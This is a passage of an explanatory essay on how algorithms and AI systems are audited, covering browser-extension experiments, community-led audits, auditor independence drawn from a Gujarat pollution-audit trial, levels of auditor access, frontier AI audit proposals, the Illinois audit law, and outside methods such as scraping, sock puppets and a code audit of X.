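The evidence for the initial drop is stronger than the evidence for the recovery. Lam and colleagues found no significant change in interest between the two weeks in their overall statistical model, and saw the rise only when they analysed the partner's advertisements separately. They also had no comparison group that kept its own advertisements throughout. Participants probably still saw their usual advertisements on their phones, which Intervenr could not reach. The researchers think they therefore underestimated how quickly people adapt.

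Wang, Huang and colleagues applied the method to X (formerly Twitter) in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024). They followed 243 users for three weeks in late 2023 and recorded more than 800,000 tweets. After a week of observation, their extension restricted each user to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random, then switched them to the other a week later. Because each user saw both feeds, the comparison was more reliable than the one in the advertising study.

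The algorithmic feed contained less news than the chronological one. Its news sources were less extreme, less aligned with the user's politics and slightly more reliable, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Users' behaviour changed with the feed, but their opinions of the platform hardly moved, so an auditor who relied on a survey alone could have concluded that the choice of feed made little difference.

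Other researchers have since made such experiments easier to set up. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to changing the order of posts with a browser extension. *Social-Annotate* (2026) describes an extension that can rewrite posts or alter the figures on a user's profile without telling participants which content it has changed. But *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) notes that extension studies still require technical skill, money and willing users, and that platforms increasingly restrict researchers' access.

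### Audits led by users and communities

In all these studies, researchers decided what to test. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes cases in which ordinary users found the fault themselves. In one, a researcher posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and the site's cropping algorithm showed only him. Other users tried the algorithm on their own pictures, compared results and found that it tended to focus on white faces and crop out Black ones, although Twitter said it had tested the service for bias beforehand. In another case, a team spent months removing gender and racial biases from software that captions images. The team learned from users only after launch that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

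Galdon-Clavell and colleagues make the same point about outside auditors, who tend to test only the hypotheses they think of. People who live with a system may know about faults that would never occur to an auditor. *Community-led AI Audits* therefore sets out a method in which affected people help choose the system, design the tests, collect the data and interpret the results. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, likewise recommend involving the people most likely to be harmed.

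Eticas's own examples mostly show a different benefit, access to people and information. Azul, a tool from the insurer Zurich, estimates a customer's age, weight and smoking habits from their face to price life insurance. For Eticas's audit of Azul, a Spanish organisation for people with Down syndrome recruited participants who trusted the organisation. For a study of ride-hailing prices in Roma neighbourhoods, a Roma organisation supplied a map of settlements that official records lacked. In the RisCanvi audit, a prisoners' rights group found the interviewees and conducted interviews. Eticas might have been unable to do this work without these partners, but it does not report that they suggested a hypothesis its auditors had missed. The cases that Shen and colleagues collected support that argument better.

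In user-led audits, people who share striking examples online can establish that a fault exists but not how common it is. They also have to see the output to notice a fault. Anyone on Twitter could notice a badly cropped picture, but Eticas found that the prisoners RisCanvi assessed were the people least aware that it existed. When a tool screens CVs, the user is a recruiter, and the applicant it may harm never sees the score.

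Training can help people with no technical background. For *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), researchers held three workshops on search results, with four, nine and eight participants. They first explained what an audit is and had participants check TikTok's published explanations against an article of the EU's Digital Services Act. This training takes a lot of staff time for a small number of auditors.

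Critics also object that these schemes make the people harmed by a system prove the harm themselves. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, argues that both technical and socio-technical audits place the main burden of accountability on "those with the fewest resources". Galdon-Clavell and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier user audits, which they say shift responsibility onto individuals who may lack the knowledge to investigate or build a case.

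Eticas responds by pairing communities with professional auditors. But its method may still ask community members to repeat experiments, recruit others and file legal requests for their own data, and none of its nine steps includes paying them. A funded study can pay participants. Lam and colleagues paid theirs the equivalent of at least $40 an hour for setting up the tool and answering surveys. Payment would not fully answer AI Now's objection, because affected people would still be looking for faults that the operator could have looked for itself.

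## Who should audit, who pays, and what the auditor may see

If affected people should not have to find the faults themselves, someone has to pay professionals to look. Usually the audited company pays and chooses the auditor. An auditor who reports failure may lose that client and put off others. Even if she never takes a bribe, this pressure can lead her to measure less than she should or give the client the benefit of the doubt.

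The main argument for having outsiders audit AI systems is that an adversarial auditor has no client to lose. Outsiders do have their own incentives, since a newspaper or campaign group gets little attention for reporting that a system works well, but those incentives give them no reason to approve a bad system.

The company choosing an auditor may want leniency, and the people who rely on the certificate can rarely tell how careful the work was. Defenders of commissioned audits can still argue that reputation keeps auditors honest, because nobody would value a certificate from a firm known for leniency. The best evidence on which influence is stronger comes from audits of factory pollution in India.

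### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to commission a yearly audit. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollution, and reported their findings to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed scientific degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

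*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how badly audits worked when plants paid for their own. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements at the lower price.

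Working with the board, the researchers ran a two-year trial at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half the plants at random and changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
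- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The other plants went on hiring and paying their own auditors. Towards the end of the trial, the engineers also took repeat readings at a sample of these plants, which let the researchers compare the honesty of the two groups:

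| | Plant hires and pays the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors placed just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings in that range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over repeat readings, all pollutants | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of particulate readings as above the limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at the same time and reported more honestly under the reformed terms, so the improvement cannot have come only from better firms joining the trial.

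The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution in the reformed group was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the economists' research network, reports a 28% reduction. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to the board's habit of saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

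The size of the drop in pollution is less certain than the change in reporting. It depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if those readings are capped. The researchers argue against capping them because those plants had records of violations. The drop was clear only for water pollution.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution did jump at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked also became more accurate at plants outside the reform. Both observations suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy helped, but neither comes from a randomised comparison.

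Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on one another. For example, if a plant can choose its auditor, an auditor gains from being known as lenient, even if someone occasionally repeats her measurements. Random assignment won't make her do the work if the fee doesn't cover the cost of an audit.

Gujarat later adopted a version of the reform across the state. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the trial, reports that the board's leaders approved random assignment, a set fee and expert rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. Plants still pay for their audits under this scheme, but the fee is fixed and software chooses the auditor. The trial did not test this combination.

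### Which of these conditions AI audits meet

AI audits meet few of these conditions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) classifies the auditors under New York's hiring law as hired by the organisation they audit. Platforms likewise choose and pay the accounting firms that audit them under the EU's Digital Services Act, and Meta pays the reviewer who checks its housing advertisements under a legal settlement. None of these arrangements includes random assignment or a central pool.

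The safeguards in AI laws resemble the ones that already failed in Gujarat. The EU law, for example, bars an auditor from serving the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. Gujarat's limit was three years, and its auditors still filed false reports. Rotation may help, but it also gives auditors a reason to become known as lenient, because they have to find a new client every few years.

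Repeat measurements are harder to arrange for AI than for smoke. An engineer can measure the same gas at the same chimney ten days later, but a developer may have changed its model by then. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that public reports on the most advanced AI systems often omit details of method that another evaluator would need to check the results.

Random assignment also requires enough interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluations of the most advanced systems, many at organisations that specialise in one subject, such as biological weapons or deception by models. A random draw could therefore assign the wrong specialist. This matters less for hiring software, where auditors mostly calculate selection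 rates.

The trial didn't measure how often AI auditors mislead anyone, and Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. But AI auditors face the same conflict of interest, and the trial gives good reason to doubt that certificates, rotation and the threat of disqualification will control it.

### What each kind of access can prove

Gujarat's auditors could measure emissions directly in the chimney, but an AI auditor may have to negotiate for comparable access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main kinds. With black-box access, the auditor supplies inputs and sees the outputs. With white-box access, she can also examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal calculations, and can train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers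 surrounding information such as documents, source code, training data, internal test results and details of how people use the system.

| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system gives lower scores to otherwise identical applicants from one group | A rare failure never happens |
| White-box | The model has a dangerous ability that its safeguards normally hide | Staff use the output as the operator intended |
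| Documents, data and staff | The developer knew of a fault before release | The running system behaves as the documents describe |

Auditors can test some claims with only black-box access. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) gives the example of an image classifier that should stay accurate on noisy images. An auditor can add the specified noise and count the mistakes without knowing how the software works.

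Casper and colleagues point out several weaknesses of this approach. A modern AI system accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks to try. She also can't examine the system's parts separately, so if a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, she may not be able to tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked the answer. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct its system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

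White-box access lets an auditor search more efficiently for inputs that make the system fail. She can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to an input would affect the output, and use them to move step by step towards such an input. With black-box access she has to find these inputs by trial and error, or develop them on another model and hope they also work on the audited one. White-box access also lets her retrain the model slightly, which can bring out abilities that its safety training had suppressed.

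Cen and Alur seem to take the opposite side, since they defend black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have. They argue that a model's training data, training procedure and untrained design are each compatible with many different finished models, so examining any of these cannot establish how the one in use behaves. Only access to the trained model can do that, and black-box access is the form that exposes the fewest secrets. It also lets an auditor apply the same test to competing products or to the next version of the same one.

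Cen and Alur agree, however, that black-box tests cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Their example is Facebook, which around 2017 began giving an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like" when it ranked posts. This promoted emotional content, and the company's own data scientists found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of the weighting from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify its choice.

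The disagreement is mostly about which claims matter. Cen and Alur use New York's hiring law as their main case, where a large sample of outputs works well for detecting a difference in average scores between groups. Casper and colleagues worry more about rare failures, which sampling often misses.

Suppose a developer states that its chatbot gives dangerous instructions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. An auditor tries 3,000 typical conversations, chosen at random, and finds no failures. She can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000, which is consistent with the developer's statement but too weak to prove it. She would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure to do that, and even then she would have learned little about how the chatbot responds to people who deliberately try to break its safeguards.

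Whether the chatbot passes depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test whose starting assumption corresponds to a legal presumption. The 3,000 conversations give no reason to fail the chatbot if the law presumes it is safe, but they are not enough to pass it if the developer has to prove its claim. A regulator should therefore assign the burden of proof before deciding how much access the auditor needs.

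An auditor who sees more of a model does not automatically write a better report. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) tested reports on 60 cases using evidence from inside a small language model. One control paired internal evidence with the wrong case, to check whether the evidence had to be relevant or only had to look technical. The paper explicitly does not conclude that white-box access improves audits in general.

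A socio-technical audit often needs access to documents and staff more than to model weights. For example, examining RisCanvi's weights could not have shown that prison workers felt unable to contradict it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that even internal teams, which have the deepest technical access, may miss behaviour that outside researchers and users see.

### Depth against independence

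The company being audited usually controls any access beyond black-box access. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), even a regulator investigating after an accident typically starts with only inputs and outputs, and needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to see more. An auditor who wants more access therefore has to keep the company willing to cooperate.

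An auditor still depends on the company for access even if a charity pays her instead. Brundage and colleagues report that developers grant access under confidential contracts, negotiated case by case, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Evaluators who want access to a developer's next model may feel pressure to soften their criticism of the current one.

Commissioned auditors may find out why a system behaves as it does, which outsiders often cannot do, but unlike outsiders they may be unable to publish what they find. Some evaluators have partly combined inside access with freedom to publish. For example, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version of one developer's safety document and was able to comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

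Companies have legitimate reasons to limit auditors' access, such as protecting trade secrets and personal data and preventing model theft. Casper and colleagues respond that an auditor can run white-box tests through a controlled connection without being able to copy the model, or work in a secure room on the company's premises. These methods protect the company's secrets, but the company still decides whether to grant access unless a law requires it.

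### What stops outsiders

Even black-box testing can be legally risky, because many platforms' terms of service forbid automated data collection or fake accounts. Christian Sandvig, who had proposed platform audits in 2014, and other researchers sued the US government over a computer crime law that appeared to make violating such terms an offence. In 2020 a federal court in Washington concluded that violating them was not a crime under that law. But a company can still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract.

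In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers used a browser extension to collect the political advertisements they saw. That summer, AlgorithmWatch ended a study of Instagram, saying Facebook had threatened it. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 after the group published research critical of the platform. A judge dismissed the case the next year, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, but by then the group had spent months defending itself.

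Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", legal protection for researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. These would help people who test products from outside, but wouldn't give anyone access to internal records.

Trade secrecy can keep information about a system even from the public body that bought it. Houston's school district rated teachers with a statistical method from the software company SAS, which refused to disclose the method to the teachers or the district. The district admitted it did not check the scores. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers pursue a claim that this violated their right to due process, since they had no meaningful way to verify their ratings. Some laws protect such secrets explicitly. Cen and Alur cite California's privacy act, which requires risk assessments from certain businesses but does not oblige them to reveal trade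 secrets.

A public buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. New South Wales, in Australia, uses this power in its 2009 public information law. When an agency hires a company to serve the public on its behalf, the contract must give the agency an immediate right of access to some of the company's records. The law exempts information whose disclosure would put the company at a substantial commercial disadvantage in relation to the agency. It also may not cover a company that only supplies software to the agency's own staff, so a buyer of AI would do well to ask for explicit audit rights.

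The EU's Digital Services Act goes further and gives researchers rights against companies they have no contract with. Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who meet certain conditions can obtain data already public on the platform. To get internal data, they apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence, funding and data security and then orders the platform to provide it. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, or measures to reduce them.

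Under this second route, access doesn't depend on the platform's goodwill, although the platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security risk. Researchers have been able to use this route only since late October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. They also have to know enough about a platform's internal data to ask for the right records.

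The European Commission has enforced researchers' access to public data under the Digital Services Act. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made their procedures for researchers too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the act. One of the three grounds was that X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves and that its application process created unnecessary obstacles. The other two concerned its paid "verified" badges and its archive of advertisements. The decision matters for auditors because it treats a restriction in a platform's terms of service as a possible breach of the law, whereas American researchers have mostly had to defend themselves against such terms.

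### The proposal for frontier AI audits

Article 40 covers large platforms and search engines. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a plan for auditing companies whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the most capable ones. Miles Brundage of the auditing institute AVERI led the work, with Casper and others from many organisations as co-authors. Several of these organisations evaluate AI models and could gain business if developers adopted the plan.

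The plan would have auditors examine the whole company. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can assess one product correctly and still misjudge the company's overall risk, because the company may have riskier models they never saw or may change the settings after the test. Components that are safe separately may also be dangerous together, and the company may protect its public product well but leave the model weights easy to steal. Auditors would therefore look at computing hardware and management as well as software, and interview staff about how they make decisions.

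They propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much an audit has established:

| Level | Length | Typical access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months at least | Some access to model internals, safety records, interviews across departments | Problems outside the sampled areas, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
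| 3 | Several years | All models, and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody foresaw | Several million dollars a year |

The first level matched the best existing practice in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommended it as the minimum for all frontier developers, and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought the third and fourth levels might become possible in 2027 if companies and governments invested quickly.

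The levels address the conflict between depth and independence by increasing both together. At the first level, auditors mainly have to disclose conflicts of interest. At the second, they also need varied sources of income, and staff must wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. From the third level up, someone other than the audited company has to pay, and an oversight body can inspect the audit. That inspection would play a similar role to the repeat readings in Gujarat. If a company withholds information without good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can.

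Under the plan by Brundage and colleagues, companies could go on paying their auditors at the only two levels of audit it recommends for now. They accept that such payments can lead to "rubber stamping", and want terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. As alternatives, they list payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, or contributions from businesses that use the models. They find insurers promising because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. They do not choose between these options because, they say, there is little evidence on how well they work, but they call for progress by the end of 2026.

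The plan covers more of the developer's organisation than most audits do, and it includes harms such as addiction and self-harm. But it concentrates on safety and security, and leaves out companies that only use someone else's model. A hospital or welfare office that bought a fully audited model would still need its own audit of how staff use its answers, and Brundage and colleagues say such assessments remain necessary.

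### The Illinois audit law

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Each such developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the act and assess its internal controls, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York have similar safety laws but do not require these audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

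The law, SB 315, has firmer rules on access than on payment. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published in part. The developer can impose security and confidentiality rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version that the state Senate passed, would let it ban the copying of documents or require the auditor to read them on its premises.

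The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, notes that the fee cannot depend on the result and that neither party can otherwise have a financial interest in the other. These rules stop a company from paying only for a favourable report, but not from hiring a different auditor the following year. The Senate's text on audits includes neither random assignment of auditors nor repeat checks by a second auditor, the main features of the Gujarat reform.

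The audit is also narrower than the one Brundage and colleagues want. The Senate's version covers catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills more than 50 people. Each developer writes its own safety framework, and the auditor checks whether the developer has followed it and met the act's other requirements. The act lists the subjects a framework must address, but it shares a weakness with SMACTR, because a developer that promises less would still find it easier to comply. The developer publishes the audit report with redactions for trade secrets and security.

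The state's attorney general enforces the law, which gives private individuals no right to sue. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the Senate's version, the audit requirement applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum first fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. By contrast, Gujarat's pollution board could have a plant's electricity cut off, and about one plant in ten had lost its utilities at least once in the year before the trial.

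## How outsiders probe a system they cannot open

Under the Illinois law, only the auditor a developer hires can see the developer's records. Journalists, academics and campaigners usually have to work out how a system treats people from its behavior. Auditors call this reverse engineering, although it doesn't recover the system's code. An auditor feeds the system chosen inputs, records the outputs, and infers which inputs affect them.

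*How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025) describes black-box and grey-box studies. In a black-box study, the auditor changes something like the user's location and checks whether the search results change. In a grey-box study, the auditor knows part of how the system works, perhaps from the company's documents, and designs experiments around one step. Researchers did this with Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" notices. They ran their own advertising campaigns and checked whether the notices left out any of the targeting criteria they had picked.

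### Changing one thing and holding the rest

Most of these experiments are based on the paired test, the method of the early housing studies. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (Urman, Smirnov and Lasser, 2024) describes an American example from the early 1970s. White and minority couples with the same background story asked about flats in 25 apartment houses. Landlords told 80% of the white couples that a flat was available, but fewer than half of the minority couples.

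To test hiring software, an auditor can submit the same CV twice under different names. If the results consistently differ, only the name can explain the difference, because the CVs are otherwise identical. Auditors of advertising systems use paired advertisements in the same way.

A test that changes only one attribute can miss discrimination that works through others. The Dutch student finance agency discriminated through factors such as distance from the parents' home, so its system would have passed if an auditor had changed a student's nationality but not the address.

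She also needs enough cases to tell a real gap from chance. Suppose a hiring tool selects 50% of CVs with one kind of name and 40% with another. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the name makes no difference (the significance level), and wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real (the power). The number of CVs she needs in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

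The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance and power. The middle term measures how much the two selection rates vary by chance, and the last is the square of the gap between them. Because the gap is squared, detecting a small one takes many CVs. To distinguish a selection rate of 50% from one of 45%, she would need about 1,560 CVs per group.

This formula assumes that the two groups contain different CVs. An auditor who submits each CV under both names often needs fewer CVs, because both groups then have the same qualifications. If the second name turned a selection into a rejection for 10% of the CVs, and never did the reverse, about 80 pairs would be enough to detect the effect. If she tests 20 attributes at the 5% significance level, she should expect about one false alarm even if none of them affects selection.

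### Seven ways to collect the evidence

The adversarial guide from Eticas lists seven methods:

| Method | What the auditor does | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads source code that the operator has published or had to disclose | Which mechanisms did the operator build? |
| Scraping | Sends repeated queries and saves the results | What does the system return under different conditions? |
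| Sock puppets | Runs artificial accounts with chosen traits and habits | How does the system respond to a given profile? |
| Crowdsourcing | Collects records of volunteers' normal use | What do real users get? |
| Experimental user audit | Has real people carry out set tasks | Do people get different results for the same request? |
| Comparative output audit | Compares predictions with what happened, or one system with another | How often is the system wrong, and for whom? |
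| Ethnographic audit | Interviews and observes the people affected | How do people experience the system? |

Auditors often combine methods. Eticas recommends that anyone who observes a system's outputs should also study its effects on people, or at least interview experts in the field.

### What published code shows about X

Eticas expects code audits to give "more conclusive findings", but few auditors have had the chance to do one. A 2025 review of 176 audits found only one that inspected source code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) added a second in November 2026, examining the recommendation code that X first published in 2023 and substantially updated in September 2025.

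The code runs to about 615,000 lines. Bekavac and Mayer started from the timeline a user sees and traced each decision backwards to the code and data that produced it. At each step they checked that the current product could actually reach that piece of code. They then sorted the components by how much an outsider can see:

| What the release contains | Example |
|---|---|
| The rule and its numbers | X drops posts older than 48 hours before ranking |
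| The rule, but not the numbers in use | X adds up predicted likes, replies and other reactions using 30 weights, all 0.0 in the published code |
| A request to a service outside the release | X's language model, Grok, labels posts as spam or violent |
| Only a name | An internal table lists "evergreen" posts |

X's release has 13 places where live code depends on something missing from the release. For example, an auditor can see which reactions X predicts but not which ones raise a post's score, because every published weight is zero.

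Outsiders can answer some narrower questions by reading the code. In 2023 it multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Those boosts no longer run. The ranking model still receives an author's verification status, but the release does not show how much that status affects the ranking.

Grok can also label a post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for metrics, and the released code doesn't use it for ranking. The code can also record how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts each user receives. That function is off by default, and an outsider can't check whether X has switched it on or how the company uses the counts.

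The typical error in a code audit is to assume that code runs because it exists. X's 2025 release still contains parts of the 2023 system, with 36 references to settings that the release no longer defines. Bekavac and Mayer would have reported these as missing parts of the live system if they had not checked which code the product could reach. That check covers only the release, and X may run something different, so they treat their results mainly as a list of what researchers should request under the EU's Digital Services Act, such as the real values of the 30 weights.

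### Scraping and sock puppets

In an audit of YouTube, Eticas scraped the top 100 videos recommended for the word "migrants", using connections that appeared to come from Canada and the UK. It analysed the thumbnails and concluded that YouTube portrayed migrants in a biased and dehumanising way in both locations.

This study has the usual weakness of scraping, in that the auditor sees what the system selected but not what else it could have selected. If most popular videos about migration have such thumbnails, a neutral algorithm would return them too. Eticas faced a similar problem when it scraped fares from Uber, Bolt and Cabify in Spain. On some routes, Uber's fares moved with those of the other two, which Eticas took as a sign of possible collusion. But traffic and demand affect all three companies, so their fares could rise together without coordination.

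Sock puppets give the auditor control over the user's behaviour as well. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) describes more than 12,000 automated sessions on YouTube's news section before the first round of the 2022 French presidential election. Each bot opened a random video, let autoplay choose the next four, and recorded the other recommendations at every step. That many sessions can give a precise picture of what passive viewers see, but adding more would not show what YouTube recommends to people who search or subscribe.

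Auditors can also use sock puppets in place of people they would hesitate to experiment on. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a study of advertising on TikTok, used them to stand in for minors.

The typical error in sock-puppet audits is to assume that the platform has classified each fake account as the kind of user it imitates. In late 2022, Eticas trained nine TikTok accounts to seem favourable, hostile or neutral towards migration, and analysed 1,620 videos that TikTok recommended to them around the US midterm elections. The recommendations hardly varied with the account's attitude and almost never concerned migration politics. Eticas concluded that TikTok personalised political content only weakly, but the results would have been the same if TikTok had never detected the accounts' attitudes.

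Later studies have dealt with this more carefully. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained 25 accounts to look left-leaning or right-leaning, then checked each account's recommendations to confirm that TikTok had learned its leaning. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), which studied YouTube from machines in Kyrgyzstan, used each puppet account only once so that one test could not affect the next. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) comes closest to a true paired test. It cloned TikTok accounts after a shared first run to try different feed controls on accounts with the same history.

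### How much of the difference is noise

Even identical accounts rarely get the same feed. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran pairs of bots at the same time, from the same country and with the same behaviour. They then compared the hashtags of the videos in the two feeds. Two videos that have ten different hashtags between them and share two are 20% similar. On average, the paired feeds were only 10% similar.

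An auditor can badly misread her results unless she compares the gap between different accounts with the gap between identical ones. Suppose a man's account and a woman's account on TikTok have a similarity of 8%, and two identical accounts reach only 10%. Nearly all of the difference between the man's and the woman's accounts is then noise, but an auditor who looked only at the 8% might report that TikTok shows men and women almost entirely different videos.

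The choice of measure matters as well. By the hashtag measure, feeds in the United States were roughly ten times as similar to one another as to most feeds from other countries. Mosnar and colleagues then used a looser measure that counts two videos as similar if they share any hashtag. By that measure, the American feeds were 80–90% similar to one another and about 65% similar to foreign ones. Location made a difference by both measures, but an auditor could have called it enormous or moderate depending on which one they used.

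### Working with real users

A crowdsourced audit avoids the problem of bots that don't behave convincingly like real users, because volunteers hand over records of what they saw in normal use. Mosnar and colleagues cite a study that combined donated records with bots and found that TikTok personalised only about 30–50% of videos to the user's interests and behaviour.

Donated records are realistic, but the auditor has no control over the conditions that produced them. If a volunteer's feed is full of diet videos, the auditor may not be able to tell whether TikTok pushed them or the volunteer kept looking for them. Volunteers may also differ from other users. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) lists unrepresentative samples among the common problems of audits without a platform's cooperation.

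In an experimental user audit, real people follow the auditor's instructions. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), a joint project with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, tested whether the grocery platform Instacart charged everyone the same prices. In September 2025, volunteers simultaneously filled their baskets with the same 18 to 20 products from the same store and sent in screenshots. Instacart showed 74% of the products at more than one price, and the highest price for those products averaged 13% above the lowest. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79.

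The design ruled out several innocent explanations. Every shopper chose pick-up or entered the store's own address, so the distance to their homes could not affect the price. One group shopped together in a conference room and saw the same pattern, so differences in location could not explain it either.

The study provides much weaker evidence about who paid more. The researchers found no meaningful link between paying more and age, race, gender or income, which fits Instacart's statement that it assigned shoppers to price tests at random. But only 193 of the 437 participants sent in usable data, an average of fewer than 40 per store, so the researchers could have missed a modest difference.

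The estimate that the price differences could cost a household about $1,200 a year applies the 7% average variation between baskets to a year's shopping. A household would lose that much only if it was repeatedly assigned to the expensive groups while others were repeatedly assigned to the cheap ones, which is unlikely if Instacart reassigns shoppers at random for each test.

### Outcomes and interviews

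A comparative output audit compares a system's predictions with what actually happened. Researchers tested Epic's sepsis model this way, using hospital records that most outsiders could not get.

A prediction can also change the outcome that the auditor checks it against. If a model's alarm leads doctors to treat a patient early and the patient stays well, the alarm looks like a mistake. A model may therefore appear less accurate as staff get better at responding to its warnings.

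Ethnographic audits cover what quantitative data leaves out. For its audit of VioGén, Spain's system for assessing the danger to women who report gender violence, Eticas analyzed outcomes and did fieldwork among 31 women whom the system had assessed. In its ride-hailing audit, it interviewed drivers, who described two problems that scraped fares could not have revealed: unclear pay, and too little protection from automated penalties when they had lawful reasons to miss work.

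It is a mistake to treat what people say in interviews as evidence of how the software works. A driver, for example, may blame the algorithm for a manager's decision, or not know that an algorithm was involved. Eticas accepts that interviews may not settle whether a system is biased, and advises auditors to interview a representative range of people.

### Why findings expire

An accurate finding can soon be out of date. *Same Cart Different Price* came out in December 2025 and described Instacart's price tests. On December 22, Instacart announced that it was ending them, according to Fortune (2025).

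X's code has the same problem. In 2023, Elon Musk said that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but by the time of the audit the public code had received only two substantial updates since its first release. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse the rewritten version that X published separately in January 2026.

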